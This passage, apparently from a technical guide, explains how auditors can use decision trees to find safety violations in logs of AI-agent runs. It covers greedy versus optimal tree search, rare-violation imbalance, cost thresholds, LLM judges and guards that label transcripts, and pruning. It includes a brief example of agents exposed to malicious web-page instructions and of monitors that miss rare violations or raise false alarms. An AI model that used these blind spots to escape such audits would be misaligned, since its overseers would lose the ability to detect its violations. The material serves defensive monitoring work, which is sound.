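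These results suggest that exact XOR patterns will seldom stay hidden in logs of ordinary use, where few conditions hold in exactly half of the runs. But an auditor who can run the agent may well test every combination of settings equally often, because that is good experimental design. This produces the one kind of log in which splitting on either flag alone gains nothing, so the auditor should look at the table of combinations directly before giving it to a greedy learner.

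### Looking ahead and keeping more candidates

A learner with *lookahead* scores a split by the best result it can reach one or more levels further down. On the 400-run log, two levels are enough, because splitting on the request and then on permission removes the full 1 bit of entropy, far more than any other pair. With 20 features, the learner has to try up to 19 follow-up splits for each possible first split, and every extra level multiplies the work. Two-level lookahead would still miss an XOR of three flags, because splitting on any two of them removes no entropy.

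More lookahead doesn't reliably give better trees either. In 1995, Sreerama Murthy and Steven Salzberg found that their own lookahead method sometimes built a substantially worse tree than greedy growth, according to *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025). Babbar and colleagues attribute this to such methods looking for the best entropy a few steps ahead, which need not lead to the best finished tree. Searching more combinations also makes a method more likely to choose a split based on a chance pattern.

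Another remedy is to keep several candidates at each node instead of one. In a recent version, the learner takes the k features with the highest scores, builds a tree from each, and keeps the best result. This helps when the right feature ranks second or third, but in the 400-run log the two flags rank last. If ten irrelevant columns each have a small accidental gain, the learner has to keep at least eleven candidates to try either flag. CN2, which keeps 15 partly built rules, has the same problem once enough irrelevant conditions score better than the flags.

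### Searching over whole trees

Optimal methods avoid myopia because they never judge a split without the tree below it. GOSDT, one of the best known, looks for the tree with the lowest value of:

Loss = (wrongly labelled runs / all runs) + λ × (number of leaves)

The auditor chooses λ, the penalty added to the loss for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf lowers the loss only if it corrects more than 1% of the runs, which is more than four runs in the 400-run log. A single leaf then has a loss of 0.51, and a split on start time has a loss of 0.47. The four-leaf XOR tree makes no errors and has a loss of 0.04, so GOSDT would choose it.

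Two shortcuts make the search feasible. Splitting on the request and then on permission produces the same four groups as splitting in the opposite order, so the program solves each group once and stores the answer. It also keeps lower and upper limits on the loss each possible first split could lead to. If one split's lower limit is above another's upper limit, the program discards the worse split and everything beneath it.

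SPLIT, the method of Babbar and colleagues, saves more time by searching exhaustively only near the top of the tree, because good trees tend to contain mostly greedy splits near their leaves. It tries every combination of splits down to a chosen depth, completes each tree greedily, and then replaces the greedy parts of the best tree with optimal ones. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, tries every feature as the next split, completes the tree greedily each time, and repeats the process further down. On the 400-run log, it would try the request as the first split, and the greedy completion would then split on permission, producing a perfect tree. LicketySPLIT could miss an XOR of three flags, which SPLIT would find by searching two levels exhaustively.

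Babbar and colleagues prove that, under the same limits, neither method can produce a tree with a higher loss on its training log than a greedy tree. The older lookahead methods had no such guarantee. They also construct data on which greedy trees do barely better than random guessing while LicketySPLIT is almost perfect. In that data, the label nearly always depends on an XOR between one feature and the majority vote of a group of others. In a small share of cases, it follows a separate group of decoy features instead. Only the decoys have any gain at first, so the greedy learner uses up its permitted depth on them.

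SPLIT and LicketySPLIT can be much faster than GOSDT. On 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle-hire scheme, with trees up to five levels deep, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds to reach its lowest losses. SPLIT took about 10 seconds and LicketySPLIT about one, with similar losses on new data. For very small trees, all three took about a second, and SPLIT was sometimes slower than GOSDT.

Researchers have applied whole-tree search to running systems as well as to tables. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025, AAAI AI alignment track) describes a search for small trees that control a machine, for example by deciding which way to push a cart to keep its pole upright. The program needs no description of how the machine works. It tries different trees, measures the results, and selects the one that reaches the goal fastest or keeps the pole up longest.

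The program skips trees that could not change the outcome. For example, suppose a tree tests whether a reading is at least 1, and the smallest reading to pass the test during the trial was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would lead to the same decisions, so the program goes straight to 3. For the cart and pole, this cut the number of trees it had to try from 2.2 million to 49,000.

These trees make decisions rather than explaining another system's, so an auditor cannot use the program as it stands to explain a log. The program also requires a machine that always responds the same way to the same action, which rules out most language-model agents. Demirović and colleagues add that the running time grows exponentially with the size of the tree. The method still shows that someone with access to a system can judge whole trees by trying them out, without scoring each split separately.

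### Does a gap of one or two points matter?

Greedy trees are nearly as accurate as optimal ones on most data. In the largest comparison so far, van der Linden and colleagues tested both kinds on 109 datasets of 250 to 100,000 cases each. On new cases, optimal trees were more accurate by an average of 1.3 percentage points with a limit of three levels, 1.6 with four and 1.7 with five. CART without a depth limit was slightly more accurate than the five-level optimal trees, but its trees were five times larger.

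Tree size matters to an auditor who has to read the rules. With 10,000 training cases from a dataset about electricity prices, an optimal tree with 8 leaves was about as accurate as a greedy tree with more than 100. Extra data doesn't close the gap between greedy and optimal trees. When van der Linden and colleagues generated data from random trees with three levels, the greedy method CART, limited to three levels, stayed at about 98% accuracy however many cases it had. Without the limit it reached 100%, but used 11 leaves where 8 were enough. Adding features made CART less accurate and increased its false splits, but didn't affect the optimal trees.

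Some researchers have objected that exhaustive search is more likely than greedy splitting to find patterns that exist only by chance. Van der Linden and colleagues confirm that this happens when there is little data and the tree's size is not tuned. When they chose the size by testing on held-out cases, the optimal trees found by exhaustive search were more robust to noise than greedy trees.

But average accuracy is the wrong measure for an auditor who is looking for one specific interaction. Suppose that the XOR pattern applies to only 4% of an agent's runs, because the rest never touch the customer database, and that a greedy tree labels those 4% no better than chance. Its accuracy falls by 2 points, close to the average gap in the comparison, even though it has missed the pattern completely. Averages over datasets can hide failures in the same way. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work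 in which the gap was 10 points on some datasets. Van der Linden and colleagues also repeated their test with a measure that gives both labels equal weight. With five levels, greedy trees were slightly better on more of the datasets, but optimal trees had the better average because they were much better on a few. An auditor can't know in advance whether optimal trees will have such a large advantage on a given log.

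Running a shallow optimal search alongside the greedy tree takes little extra time. In timing tests on artificial data, van der Linden and colleagues found the best two-level tree for 100,000 cases and 300 yes-or-no features in seconds. Four levels took minutes with 250 features and more than two hours with 300. Numeric features raise the feature count quickly, because the researchers turned each one into as many as ten yes-or-no features. An auditor who already suspects a particular pair of conditions can check a table of the four combinations instead of running a search.

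An optimal search can also rule out a pattern, which a greedy search cannot. Suppose most of the 400 runs in a log are safe, and a two-level search with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf returns a single leaf. Picking out a group of runs by two conditions takes three leaves, and the two extra leaves add a penalty equal to eight errors, so the larger tree is worthwhile only if it corrects more than eight runs. The auditor therefore knows that no combination of one or two recorded conditions picks out a group in which violations outnumber safe runs by more than eight. A greedy learner could return the same single leaf even if the log contained the pattern with the two flags.

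## Why rare violations vanish from the tree

An optimal search looks for groups in which violations outnumber safe runs. If violations are rare, the log may contain no such group, even when one recorded condition makes a violation many times more likely. Greedy and optimal learners can then both return a tree that labels every run safe and is right about almost all of them.

A third invented log holds 10,000 runs, and 20 of them are violations, a base rate of 0.2%. One feature, "credential visible", records whether a password or access key appeared in anything the agent read during the run.

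| Group | Runs | Violations | Violation rate | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential visible | 100 | 15 | 15% | safe |
| No credential visible | 9,900 | 5 | 0.05% | safe |
| Whole log | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | safe |

A violation is 75 times as likely in a run with a visible credential as in the log overall, which is useful for an auditor to know. But 85 of the 100 runs with a visible credential are safe, so both leaves get the label "safe". The tree has an accuracy of 99.8% and a recall of zero for violations, the same as a program that labels every run safe.

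Rare violations may vanish from the tree because of the majority vote at the leaf, the score that ranks the splits, or the small number of violations. A fix for one of these causes may not help with the others.

### The vote, the score and the shortage of cases

In this log, violations vanish mainly because of the majority vote. The entropy of the whole log is only 0.0208 bits, because almost every run is safe. Splitting on "credential visible" gains 0.0085 bits, which is far less than the gains in the 16-run log. But it is 41% of this log's entropy, and over 100 times what an irrelevant yes-or-no column would gain by chance on average. ID3 would therefore make the split, and the majority vote would then label both sides "safe". GOSDT would not make the split, because doing so corrects no errors.

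The split score can also hide rare violations, because some programs split only if the gain reaches a fixed minimum. A minimum of 0.03 bits would not have changed the tree for the 16-run log, but here it would prevent a split even on a feature that perfectly separated all 20 violations.

The base rate also affects which feature ranks first. Suppose the log has another column, "live data touched", which is true for 1,400 runs, including 19 of the violations. The last column of the table below gives the gain each feature would have if half of all runs were violations but the feature's frequency among violations and among safe runs stayed the same.

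| Feature | Share of violations that have it | Share of safe runs that have it | Gain in this log | Gain if half the runs were violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential visible | 75% | 0.9% | 0.0085 | 0.516 |
| Live data touched | 95% | 13.8% | 0.0049 | 0.561 |

The order reverses, although both features are related to the violations in the same way as before. The effect is even stronger with CART's Gini index, which scores "credential visible" about ten times as high as "live data touched" in the 10,000-run log. *Learning Decision Trees for Unbalanced Data* (Cieslak and Chawla, 2008) compared several split scores at ratios of one to one and one to ten, and also found that the Gini index was the most sensitive to imbalance.

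An auditor who follows "live data touched" misses one violation instead of five, but has to read 1,400 transcripts instead of 100. Which order is better depends on how much a missed violation matters, but the base rate determines which one the learner picks, without anyone having made that judgment.

No score or voting rule can make up for having too few violations. After the split on "credential visible", five violations remain among 9,900 runs. A learner with 20 yes-or-no features can combine three of them in 9,120 ways, counting both values of each. If every combination held in about 50 runs, roughly two combinations would include at least two of the five violations by chance. A leaf defined by one of these combinations would show a violation rate of 4% or more, at least 20 times the base rate, without reflecting any real pattern.

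Researchers call a leaf or rule that correctly classifies only a few training cases a *small disjunct*. *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) was an early account of how such leaves make far more errors than large ones. *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning* (Weiss) measured this on 30 datasets. For one of them, Vote, C4.5 built a tree with 50 leaves, 45 of which correctly classified fewer than ten training cases each. On new cases, leaves that had correctly classified at most four training cases produced 5.1% of the correct answers and 73% of the errors.

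The pattern was weaker on some of the other datasets, mainly those where the tree's overall error rate was high, but errors were always heavily concentrated in the small leaves when that rate was below 12%. A tree for a log with few violations will nearly always be in that range, so an auditor should expect its small leaves, where the rarest kinds of violation end up, to be the unreliable ones. Weiss reports that attempts to make small leaves more accurate without harming the large ones had brought marginal improvements at best. Pruning removes most of these small leaves, and it may also remove the useful split on "credential visible", since both sides of that split predict the same label.

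### Ranking the leaves

The simplest remedy is to rank the leaves by violation rate instead of labelling each one by majority vote. The auditor then reads transcripts from the highest-ranked leaves first. In the 10,000-run log, the first 100 transcripts read this way contain 15 violations. An auditor who picked transcripts at random would have to read about 7,500 to find as many.

In *Path-Based Failure and Evolution Management*, Chen, Accardi and colleagues (2004) used trees in a similar way to find faults in the auction site eBay. They trained a tree on logs of the path each user request took through the site, to separate failed requests from successful ones. The features were the components that handled the request, such as the machine, the software version and the database. They took the branches that led to failures as candidate causes.

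They compared the tree with *association rules*, a method that lists every combination of features seen together with a failure and ranks them by the share of requests that failed. The test used ten logs of real failures from the live site. Four of the logs contained two independent faults, which made 14 faults in all. Each log had about 50 features, which together tracked 260 machines, 300 types of request, 7 software versions and 40 databases. Both methods found 13 of the 14 faults (93%). The tree produced 23% false positives, and the association rules produced 50%.

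Fourteen faults are too few to show that trees are generally better at this. They do show that a tree can identify the right component in a real log, and that listing every suspicious combination produces many more false leads. Chen and colleagues also had far more traffic than most auditors have, since eBay handled hundreds of millions of requests a day. They point out that heavy traffic exposes rare behaviour and makes the statistics more certain.

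They discarded any candidate that explained only a small part of the failures, which makes sense for a team trying to get a website working again. A safety audit would need to use this filter with care, because a condition behind only one violation in 20 may matter a great deal to an auditor if that violation was the serious one.

The version that eBay put into service looks for the single fault behind the largest number of failures instead of building a full tree, and takes less than three seconds to analyse 200,000 requests. Ranking by number of failures can give a different order from ranking by failure rate. In the 10,000-run log, "live data touched" has more violations than "credential visible" (19 against 15) but a much lower violation rate (1.4% against 15%). An auditor should therefore report both the number and the rate of violations for each leaf.

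Ranking by the raw rate has a flaw, because a leaf with one run that happens to be a violation has a rate of 100% and goes to the top. A common correction, which Cieslak and Chawla apply to all their trees, is the *Laplace estimate*. For a leaf with n runs, k of them violations, it replaces k / n with:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary violation and one imaginary safe run to every leaf. It works badly when the base rate is 0.2%. A leaf with three safe runs and no violations gets an estimate of 1/5, or 20%, while a leaf with 15 violations in 100 runs gets 16/102, or 15.7%, so the leaf with no violations ranks as the riskier of the two.

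Adding imaginary runs in the same proportions as the log is safer. If ten are added to each leaf, with 0.2% of them counted as violations, the leaf with three safe runs gets an estimated violation rate of 0.15% and the risky leaf gets 13.7%. The leaf with a single violating run gets 9.3%, which keeps it near the top of the list without putting it first.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

An auditor who reads transcripts until time runs out needs only a ranking, but a monitor that raises alarms needs a threshold. Majority vote sets that threshold at 50%, which is right only if a missed violation is exactly as bad as a false alarm.

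Suppose the operator decides that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. If a leaf has a violation rate of p, then staying silent costs 20p per run on average, and raising an alarm costs 1 − p. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

The risky leaf, at 15%, is well above this, so the monitor flags its 100 runs. Recall rises from zero to 75%, and precision is 15%. Accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.1% because the tree now makes 90 errors instead of 20, so choosing by accuracy would favour the monitor that catches no violations. If each miss counts as 20 false alarms, the weighted total of errors drops from 400 to 185, from 85 false alarms and five misses.

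A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is often enough. In this tree, flagging the risky leaf is worthwhile if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, and flagging the other leaf is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 1,979 times as bad. Any ratio between those gives the same decisions, so an operator who can't say whether a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms or 200 can still use the tree.

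The ratio does affect which feature is better. If the monitor could use only one, "live data touched" would have a weighted error of 1,401 at a ratio of 20 (1,381 false alarms plus one miss counted 20 times), compared with 185 for "credential visible". It becomes the better feature only if a miss counts as more than 324 false alarms. Such a ratio might well be reasonable for an agent that could delete a hospital's records, and much too high for one that drafts newsletters.

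### Weighting the violations

Unlike a threshold, which changes the labels of a finished tree, *class weights* change how the learner builds the tree. The learner counts each violation as multiple runs, both when it scores a split and when it labels a leaf. A common choice is to give the two labels equal total weight. The log has 9,980 safe runs and 20 violations, so each violation gets a weight of 499.

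The risky leaf then has a total weight of 15 × 499 = 7,485 for violations and 85 for safe runs, so the tree shows a violation rate of 98.9%, although the true rate is 15%. Someone who copied the weighted rate into an audit report would tell the company that a visible credential almost guarantees a violation, when most such runs are safe.

If q is the weighted share in a leaf and w is the weight on each violation, the true share is:

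p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

For the risky leaf, the unrounded q is 0.98877, and the formula gives back 15%. The other leaf has a weighted share of 20.1%, which converts to 0.05%. It is even simpler to send the original runs down the finished tree and count them without weights. An auditor who has only the tree needs the formula and has to ask which weights the learner used.

Equal class weights also imply a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With a weight of 499, the majority vote flags every leaf whose true violation rate is above 0.2%, which is the right policy only if a miss is as bad as 499 false alarms. If the operator considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms, the weight should be 20. Violations then make up 77.9% of the risky leaf's weighted total, and the vote flags it.

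Weights also change the shape of the tree. With a weight of 499, the learner splits first on "live data touched", which has the highest gain in the last column of the earlier table. Without weights, it splits first on "credential visible". The order matters less if the tree is deep enough to use both features, but in a shallow tree the weight may determine which one the auditor sees.

Weighting violations adds no information. A violation with a weight of 499 is still one run, but a leaf that contains it by accident looks as if it holds hundreds of violations. If the program has a safeguard such as a minimum leaf size, the auditor should check that it counts runs rather than weight.

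### Resampling

An auditor can change which runs are in the table instead of weighting them. *Undersampling* discards safe runs at random, and *oversampling* adds violations.

Undersampling the log until the labels are equal would keep only 20 of the 9,980 safe runs. The chance that none of those 20 has a visible credential is about 84%. In most such samples, then, the rule "if a credential is visible, expect a violation" would have 15 supporting runs and no exceptions, although the full log contains 85 exceptions. Milder undersampling discards fewer safe runs, and the auditor can still recover the true rates by running the full log through the tree.

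The simplest form of oversampling copies the violations, which has much the same effect as weighting them. SMOTE instead creates artificial violations at random points between pairs of real ones. For example, from one violation with 40 steps and another with 64, it might create one with 52. The artificial rows may help a learner draw a smoother boundary, but they have no transcripts, so an auditor who wants to check a leaf by reading its runs has to remove them first.

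Cieslak and Chawla tested resampling with four split scores on 19 datasets, in which the rarer label made up between 2% and 37% of cases. For each dataset and split score, a program searched for the best amount of undersampling and then the best amount of SMOTE. They judged the trees by *AUROC*, the probability that a tree ranks a randomly chosen case with the rare label above a randomly chosen case with the common one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

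Resampling generally helped C4.5 and CART. On a set of 11,183 mammography records, where 2% of cases had the rarer label, it raised C4.5's AUROC from 0.889 to 0.909 and CART's from 0.858 to 0.905. The best mixture for C4.5 discarded 32% of the common cases and added 3.7 artificial cases for every real rare one. About one case in eight then had the rare label, so this result gives little support for resampling until both labels are equally common.

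### A split score without the base rate

The other two scores in the comparison depend less on the base rate. One is the *Hellinger distance*, which Cieslak and Chawla proposed as a split score for trees. Let r be the share of violations that have a feature and f the share of safe runs that have it. The distance is:

d = √[(√r − √f)² + (√(1 − r) − √(1 − f))²]

The Hellinger distance is zero if the feature is equally common in both groups and √2, about 1.414, if the feature separates them perfectly. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so the distance would stay the same if the log had a hundred times as many safe runs and the feature were just as common among them. "Credential visible" scores 0.919 and "live data touched" scores 0.927, so a Hellinger tree would split on "live data touched".

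The remaining score, DKM, comes from Dietterich, Kearns and Mansour and depends slightly on the base rate. DKM and Hellinger distance produced almost the same trees, with tied results on 15 of the 19 datasets. Without resampling, both ranked cases better than C4.5 and CART, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the mammography records, the Hellinger tree's AUROC was 0.912, slightly higher than C4.5's with resampling.

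Resampling made the Hellinger trees worse on 14 of the 19 datasets. Cieslak and Chawla think their search overfitted the amount of resampling to the tuning data. They recommend training Hellinger trees on the original data instead of resampling. But the advantage of these trees over C4.5 with resampling was not statistically significant, so their recommendation depends partly on the Hellinger tree being simpler and taking less computation to build.

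There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to an audit. First, the rarest label in their tests was ten times as common as the violations in the 10,000-run log. Second, AUROC, like the Hellinger distance, does not depend on the base rate. "Credential visible" alone has an AUROC of 0.871, and "live data touched" alone has one of 0.906, even though 98.6% of the runs it flags are safe. An auditor with limited time to read transcripts should also compare the trees by the precision of their top-ranked leaves.

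The Hellinger distance only chooses splits. The tree's leaves still predict "safe" under a majority vote, so the auditor also needs a ranking or a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is. In *Hellinger Distance Trees for Imbalanced Streams*, Lyon, Brooke and colleagues (2014) extended the idea to trees that learn from a continuing stream of cases, such as a log that grows daily. They consider imbalance particularly acute in streams.

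### Labels from an automated judge

All of these remedies assume that the 20 violations in the table are real and that there are no others. Checking this by hand would mean reading 10,000 transcripts, so an auditor is more likely to use a *judge*, a language model that labels each transcript as containing a violation or not.

Suppose the judge has a recall of 95% and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe runs. It finds 19 of the 20 violations but also flags about 100 of the 9,980 safe runs. Only 16% of the roughly 119 runs labelled "violation" are actual violations. The apparent base rate is 1.2%, six times the true rate of 0.2%.

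Judges tend to make the same mistake in similar situations, so their false alarms can add misleading splits to the tree, whereas evenly spread ones would only make its splits less clear. Suppose that 400 runs include a web page with malicious instructions, that the agent ignored them every time, and that the judge flagged 60 of these runs anyway. Splitting on "malicious instructions seen" would then gain 0.017 bits on the judge's labels, compared with 0.004 for "credential visible". The tree would split on it first and produce a leaf with a violation rate of 15%, the same as in the leaf for visible credentials. Nothing in the table would show that only the credential leaf reflects the agent's behaviour and that the other results from the judge's mistakes.

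A clear labelling rule can prevent some of these errors. In *HazardAuditor*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) label a run by what the agent tries to do, not by what it sees. If an agent reads an instruction to steal a password and refuses, the run is safe, but if it calls a tool to send the password, the run is unsafe even if the call fails. They used such labels to train a *guard*, a model that classifies an agent's log as safe or unsafe.

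On a test with several kinds of agent, their guard was up to 16.5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier one. Where the difference was largest, the earlier guard must therefore have been wrong in at least 16.5% of cases. A guard that flagged 16.5% of safe runs would raise about 1,650 false alarms on the 10,000-run log.

The test set contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, which is fair for comparing guards but a poor guide to how one will perform on a real log. If a judge has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, 99% of the runs it flags in a balanced test would be unsafe, compared with 16% in the 10,000-run log. An auditor who sees a judge's published accuracy should look for its false-alarm rate on safe runs and multiply that by the number of safe runs in the log to estimate how many false alarms it will raise.

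Others use a model only to draft labels. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,794 runs of coding agents, containing over 63,000 steps. The labels recorded when and why a run failed at its task, not whether it broke a safety rule. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited its evidence. Two people then read each complete run, checked the evidence and settled every label because, as Zhao and colleagues note, even strong models often misjudge output that involves code.

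The two readers agreed well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. Some of that agreement may come from the draft both had seen. The study also suggests why a judge needs the whole transcript. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, but the median run showed no outward sign of it until about step 16.

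#### Correcting the judge by hand

Reading all 10,000 runs this way would take too long, but checking part of the log is often enough. The auditor first reads the 119 flagged runs and finds that 19 are real violations. If 119 are too many to read, the auditor can read a random sample of them instead. If 6 of 40 sampled runs are real violations, the estimate for all 119 is 119 × 6/40, or about 18.

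The auditor then reads a random sample of the 9,881 runs that the judge did not flag and scales up the number of violations in the same way. The estimated total is the sum of the estimates for the two groups. The sample of unflagged runs is only weak evidence of how many violations the judge missed. The judge missed one, which a sample of 1,000 runs would probably not include. But if the judge had missed 28, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about one time in 20. A sample with no violations therefore does not show that the judge missed none, and the auditor should give a range for recall instead of a single figure.

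There is a shortcut that uses only the judge's known error rates. If a is the share of runs that the judge flags, r its recall and f its false-alarm rate, then the true base rate is:

b = (a − f) / (r − f)

With a = 1.188%, r = 95% and f = 1%, the formula gives the correct rate, 0.2%. But if the false-alarm rate were 1.1%, the same count of flagged runs would imply about nine violations instead of 20. At 1.2%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring the false-alarm rate closely enough is hard, because a test on 1,000 safe runs could easily produce seven false alarms or 13. When violations are rarer than false alarms, the formula is too sensitive to errors in f to rely on, and the auditor has to read the flagged runs.

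The auditor should also put the hand-checked labels back into the table before growing the final tree. Once the 100 false alarms are marked safe, "malicious instructions seen" loses its gain and "credential visible" returns to the top of the tree. Even an auditor with only an hour can read a few flagged runs from each leaf. Ten runs from the leaf with malicious instructions would all be safe, which would reveal the judge's mistake.

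## Pruning, and what it removes

Even if every label is correct, a tree can contain rules that won't hold on new runs. The tree from the 16-run log has a leaf with a single run, because length happened to separate one violation from three safe runs.

Chance alone could easily produce such a split. A column filled by tossing a coin for each run would separate those four runs perfectly one time in eight. With 20 such columns, there is about a 93% chance that at least one would do so. A tree that fits accidents of its log is *overfitting*. Catlett explains in *Overpruning Large Decision Trees* that the lower nodes are the most prone to overfitting because they rest on few cases and often test irrelevant features.

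A learner can guard against overfitting by stopping early, before it makes doubtful splits, or by growing the full tree and cutting it back.

### Stopping early

*A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees* (Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro, 1997) lists three rules for stopping a tree's growth earlier than basic ID3 does. Growth stops at a node when it holds too few cases, when no feature passes a significance test, or when the best split scores too low.

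Requiring a minimum number of cases per leaf prevents the tree from representing exceptions, so a violation that happened once can never have its own leaf. Significance tests have much the same effect, because small nodes rarely pass them.

A minimum score for splits has the same limitation as greedy splitting, because it judges each split without considering the splits that could follow. Esposito and colleagues illustrate this with eight cases and two numeric features, where the label is positive if both features have the same sign. No first split gains anything, as with the two flags in the 400-run log, so the learner stops at the root, even though a tree with four leaves would classify all eight cases correctly.

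Growing the full tree avoids this problem, provided the learner reaches the useful splits before it exhausts the logged runs. The learner then needs a way to decide which branches to remove.

### Three ways to cut a tree back

#### Reduced-error pruning

Quinlan's simplest method tests each branch on runs that the learner did not use to grow the tree.

1. Set some runs aside and grow a full tree on the rest.
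2. Send the held-out runs down the tree.
3. At each of the lowest splits, count the errors that the held-out runs produce with the split in place, and the errors they would produce if a single leaf replaced it.
4. Put in the leaf if it makes no more errors than the split, then move up the tree and repeat.

In symbols, the method prunes the branch below node t when:

e(t) ≤ Σ e(s)

Here e(t) is the number of held-out errors with a leaf at t, and the sum covers the leaves s of the existing branch.

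Suppose five held-out runs, also invented, reach the node with extra write access and no conflicting instructions. Three are short and safe, and two are long. If both long runs are safe, the split on length makes two errors and a leaf labelled "safe" makes none, so pruning removes the split. If one long run is a violation, both options make one error, and pruning still removes the split. Pruning keeps the split only if both long runs are violations.

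Esposito and colleagues prove that this method finds the smallest of the pruned trees that are most accurate on the held-out runs. But it ignores the evidence from the runs used to grow the tree, so it tends to prune too much, which is a serious problem for rare violations. If the auditor holds out a fifth of the log, a kind of violation that occurred three times has about an even chance of not appearing among the held-out runs, in which case the method would remove the branch that catches it.

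#### Cost-complexity pruning

CART's method charges a penalty for each leaf. For each split t, it calculates how much the error rate would rise per leaf removed:

α(t) = (R(t) − R(T)) / (L − 1)

R(t) is the share of all runs that the tree would get wrong at t if t were a leaf. R(T) is the share it gets wrong with the existing branch, and L is the number of leaves on that branch. CART removes the branch with the lowest α, recalculates α for the remaining branches, and repeats this until only one leaf remains.

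Replacing the split on length with a leaf adds one error in 16 runs and saves one leaf, so its α is 1/16. CART removes the split once the penalty per leaf exceeds that. The 16-run log produces this sequence of trees:

| Penalty per leaf | Leaves | Errors on the log | Features still in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/16 | 4 | 0 | write access, conflicting instructions, length |
| 1/16 to 2/16 | 3 | 1 | write access, conflicting instructions |
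| 2/16 to 3/16 | 2 | 3 | write access |
| above 3/16 | 1 | 6 | none |

The first cut removes length from the tree altogether. The calculation counts only the one long run at this node as evidence for the split, not the two long runs with violations in the leaf for conflicting instructions.

GOSDT uses the same kind of penalty but searches all possible trees, while CART considers only pruned versions of one greedy tree. CART chooses among these versions by testing them on held-out runs or by cross-validation, which repeats the test with different parts of the log held out.

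CART's designers also proposed the *one-standard-error rule*, which takes the smallest tree whose error rate is within one standard error of the lowest. With an error rate of e on N held-out runs, the standard error is:

√(e(1 − e) / N)

Suppose the auditor holds out 2,000 of the 10,000 runs, including four violations. A tree that catches one of the four without any false alarms has an error rate of 0.15%, with a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. A single leaf labelled "safe" has an error rate of 0.2%, which is within one standard error of the tree's, so an auditor following the rule would choose the single leaf.

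#### C4.5's pessimistic estimate

C4.5 prunes with the same runs that it used to grow the tree. Because a tree looks too good on those runs, C4.5 assumes a higher error rate for each leaf. If a leaf has n runs and e errors, C4.5 finds the error rate p at which a random sample of n runs would contain e errors or fewer with a probability of 25%, the default level:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.25, summed from i = 0 to e

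C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from n. The expected number of errors is n × p. For the split on length, the calculation is:

| Leaf | Runs | Errors on the log | Assumed error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 steps, safe | 3 | 0 | 0.370 | 1.11 |
| More than 50 steps, violation | 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| Both leaves together | 4 | 0 | | 1.86 |
| One leaf in place of the split, safe | 4 | 1 | 0.544 | 2.17 |

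The split has the lower total, so C4.5's pruning would keep it, but a stopping rule blocks it. By default, at least two branches of a split must each hold two or more runs, and here one branch has only one. The same rule would exclude the threshold of 52.5 steps, which scored best for these four runs when the learner used the step count.

The estimate is less strict than it looks because it raises the expected errors on both sides of the comparison. Esposito and colleagues found that C4.5 tends to prune too little. They also object that the runs in a leaf are not a random sample, since the learner chose its splits to fit them.

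An older version of the method, which adds half an error per leaf, can fail badly. Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro, in *A Further Study of Pruning Methods in Decision Tree Induction*, give an example of 1,024 cases with random features and random labels. A tree with 990 leaves could fit them all without having learned anything. The method would still keep this tree, because it estimates 495 errors for the tree and 512.5 for a single leaf, and it would prune only if the difference were within a margin of 16.

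C4.5 can also replace a split with the larger of its branches, an operation called *grafting*. This can repair the eight-leaf tree for the 400-run log, which splits on start time before the two flags. The eight leaves together have about 10.9 expected errors. If C4.5 removes the split on start time and sends all 400 runs down one of its branches, the four remaining leaves have about 5.5, so it keeps the smaller tree, which has the right rules. Grafting works here only because the learner kept growing the tree until it split on the flags.

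### What pruning does to accuracy and size

Esposito and colleagues compared six pruning methods, some in several versions, in 3,375 experiments. They usually split each dataset at random 25 times into cases for growing, pruning and testing. Pruning rarely made trees less accurate. Reduced-error pruning and the one-standard-error rule tended to cut too much, while C4.5's method tended to cut too little.

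In an earlier comparison, Mingers (1989) favoured methods that use separate pruning data. Esposito and colleagues found no general advantage for these methods, since holding cases back leaves fewer to grow the tree. They attribute the disagreement to differences in experimental design. In *The effects of pruning methods on the predictive accuracy of induced decision trees*, Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro (1999) repeat their comparison on 14 datasets with cross-validation and report that most of their earlier conclusions held.

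Pruning also doesn't stop trees from growing as the log gets longer. In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997), Oates and Jensen tested five pruning methods on 19 datasets. Tree size often rose in proportion to the number of training cases, even when accuracy did not improve significantly. Discarding cases at random often gave much smaller trees that were just as accurate. If an auditor's tree has twice as many leaves as it had six months ago, the log may have doubled in length, so the extra leaves don't by themselves show that the agent has found new ways to break the rules.

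More data can still make trees more accurate. In ten noisy domains, Catlett compared trees grown on 3,000 or 5,000 cases with trees grown on half as many. The larger training sets gave more accurate trees in all ten domains, although the trees were roughly 30–90% bigger.

Accuracy is a poor guide to pruning when one label is rare, as some results from Esposito and colleagues show. In a set of Swiss heart-disease records, one label made up only 6.5% of cases, and unpruned trees made more errors than a program that always predicted the common label. Pruning the tree to a single leaf therefore improved its accuracy significantly, although a single leaf can't identify any of the rare cases.

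### How pruning deletes the credential rule

The same thing happens in the 10,000-run log. Both leaves of the split on "credential visible" predict "safe", so the tree makes 20 errors with or without the split.

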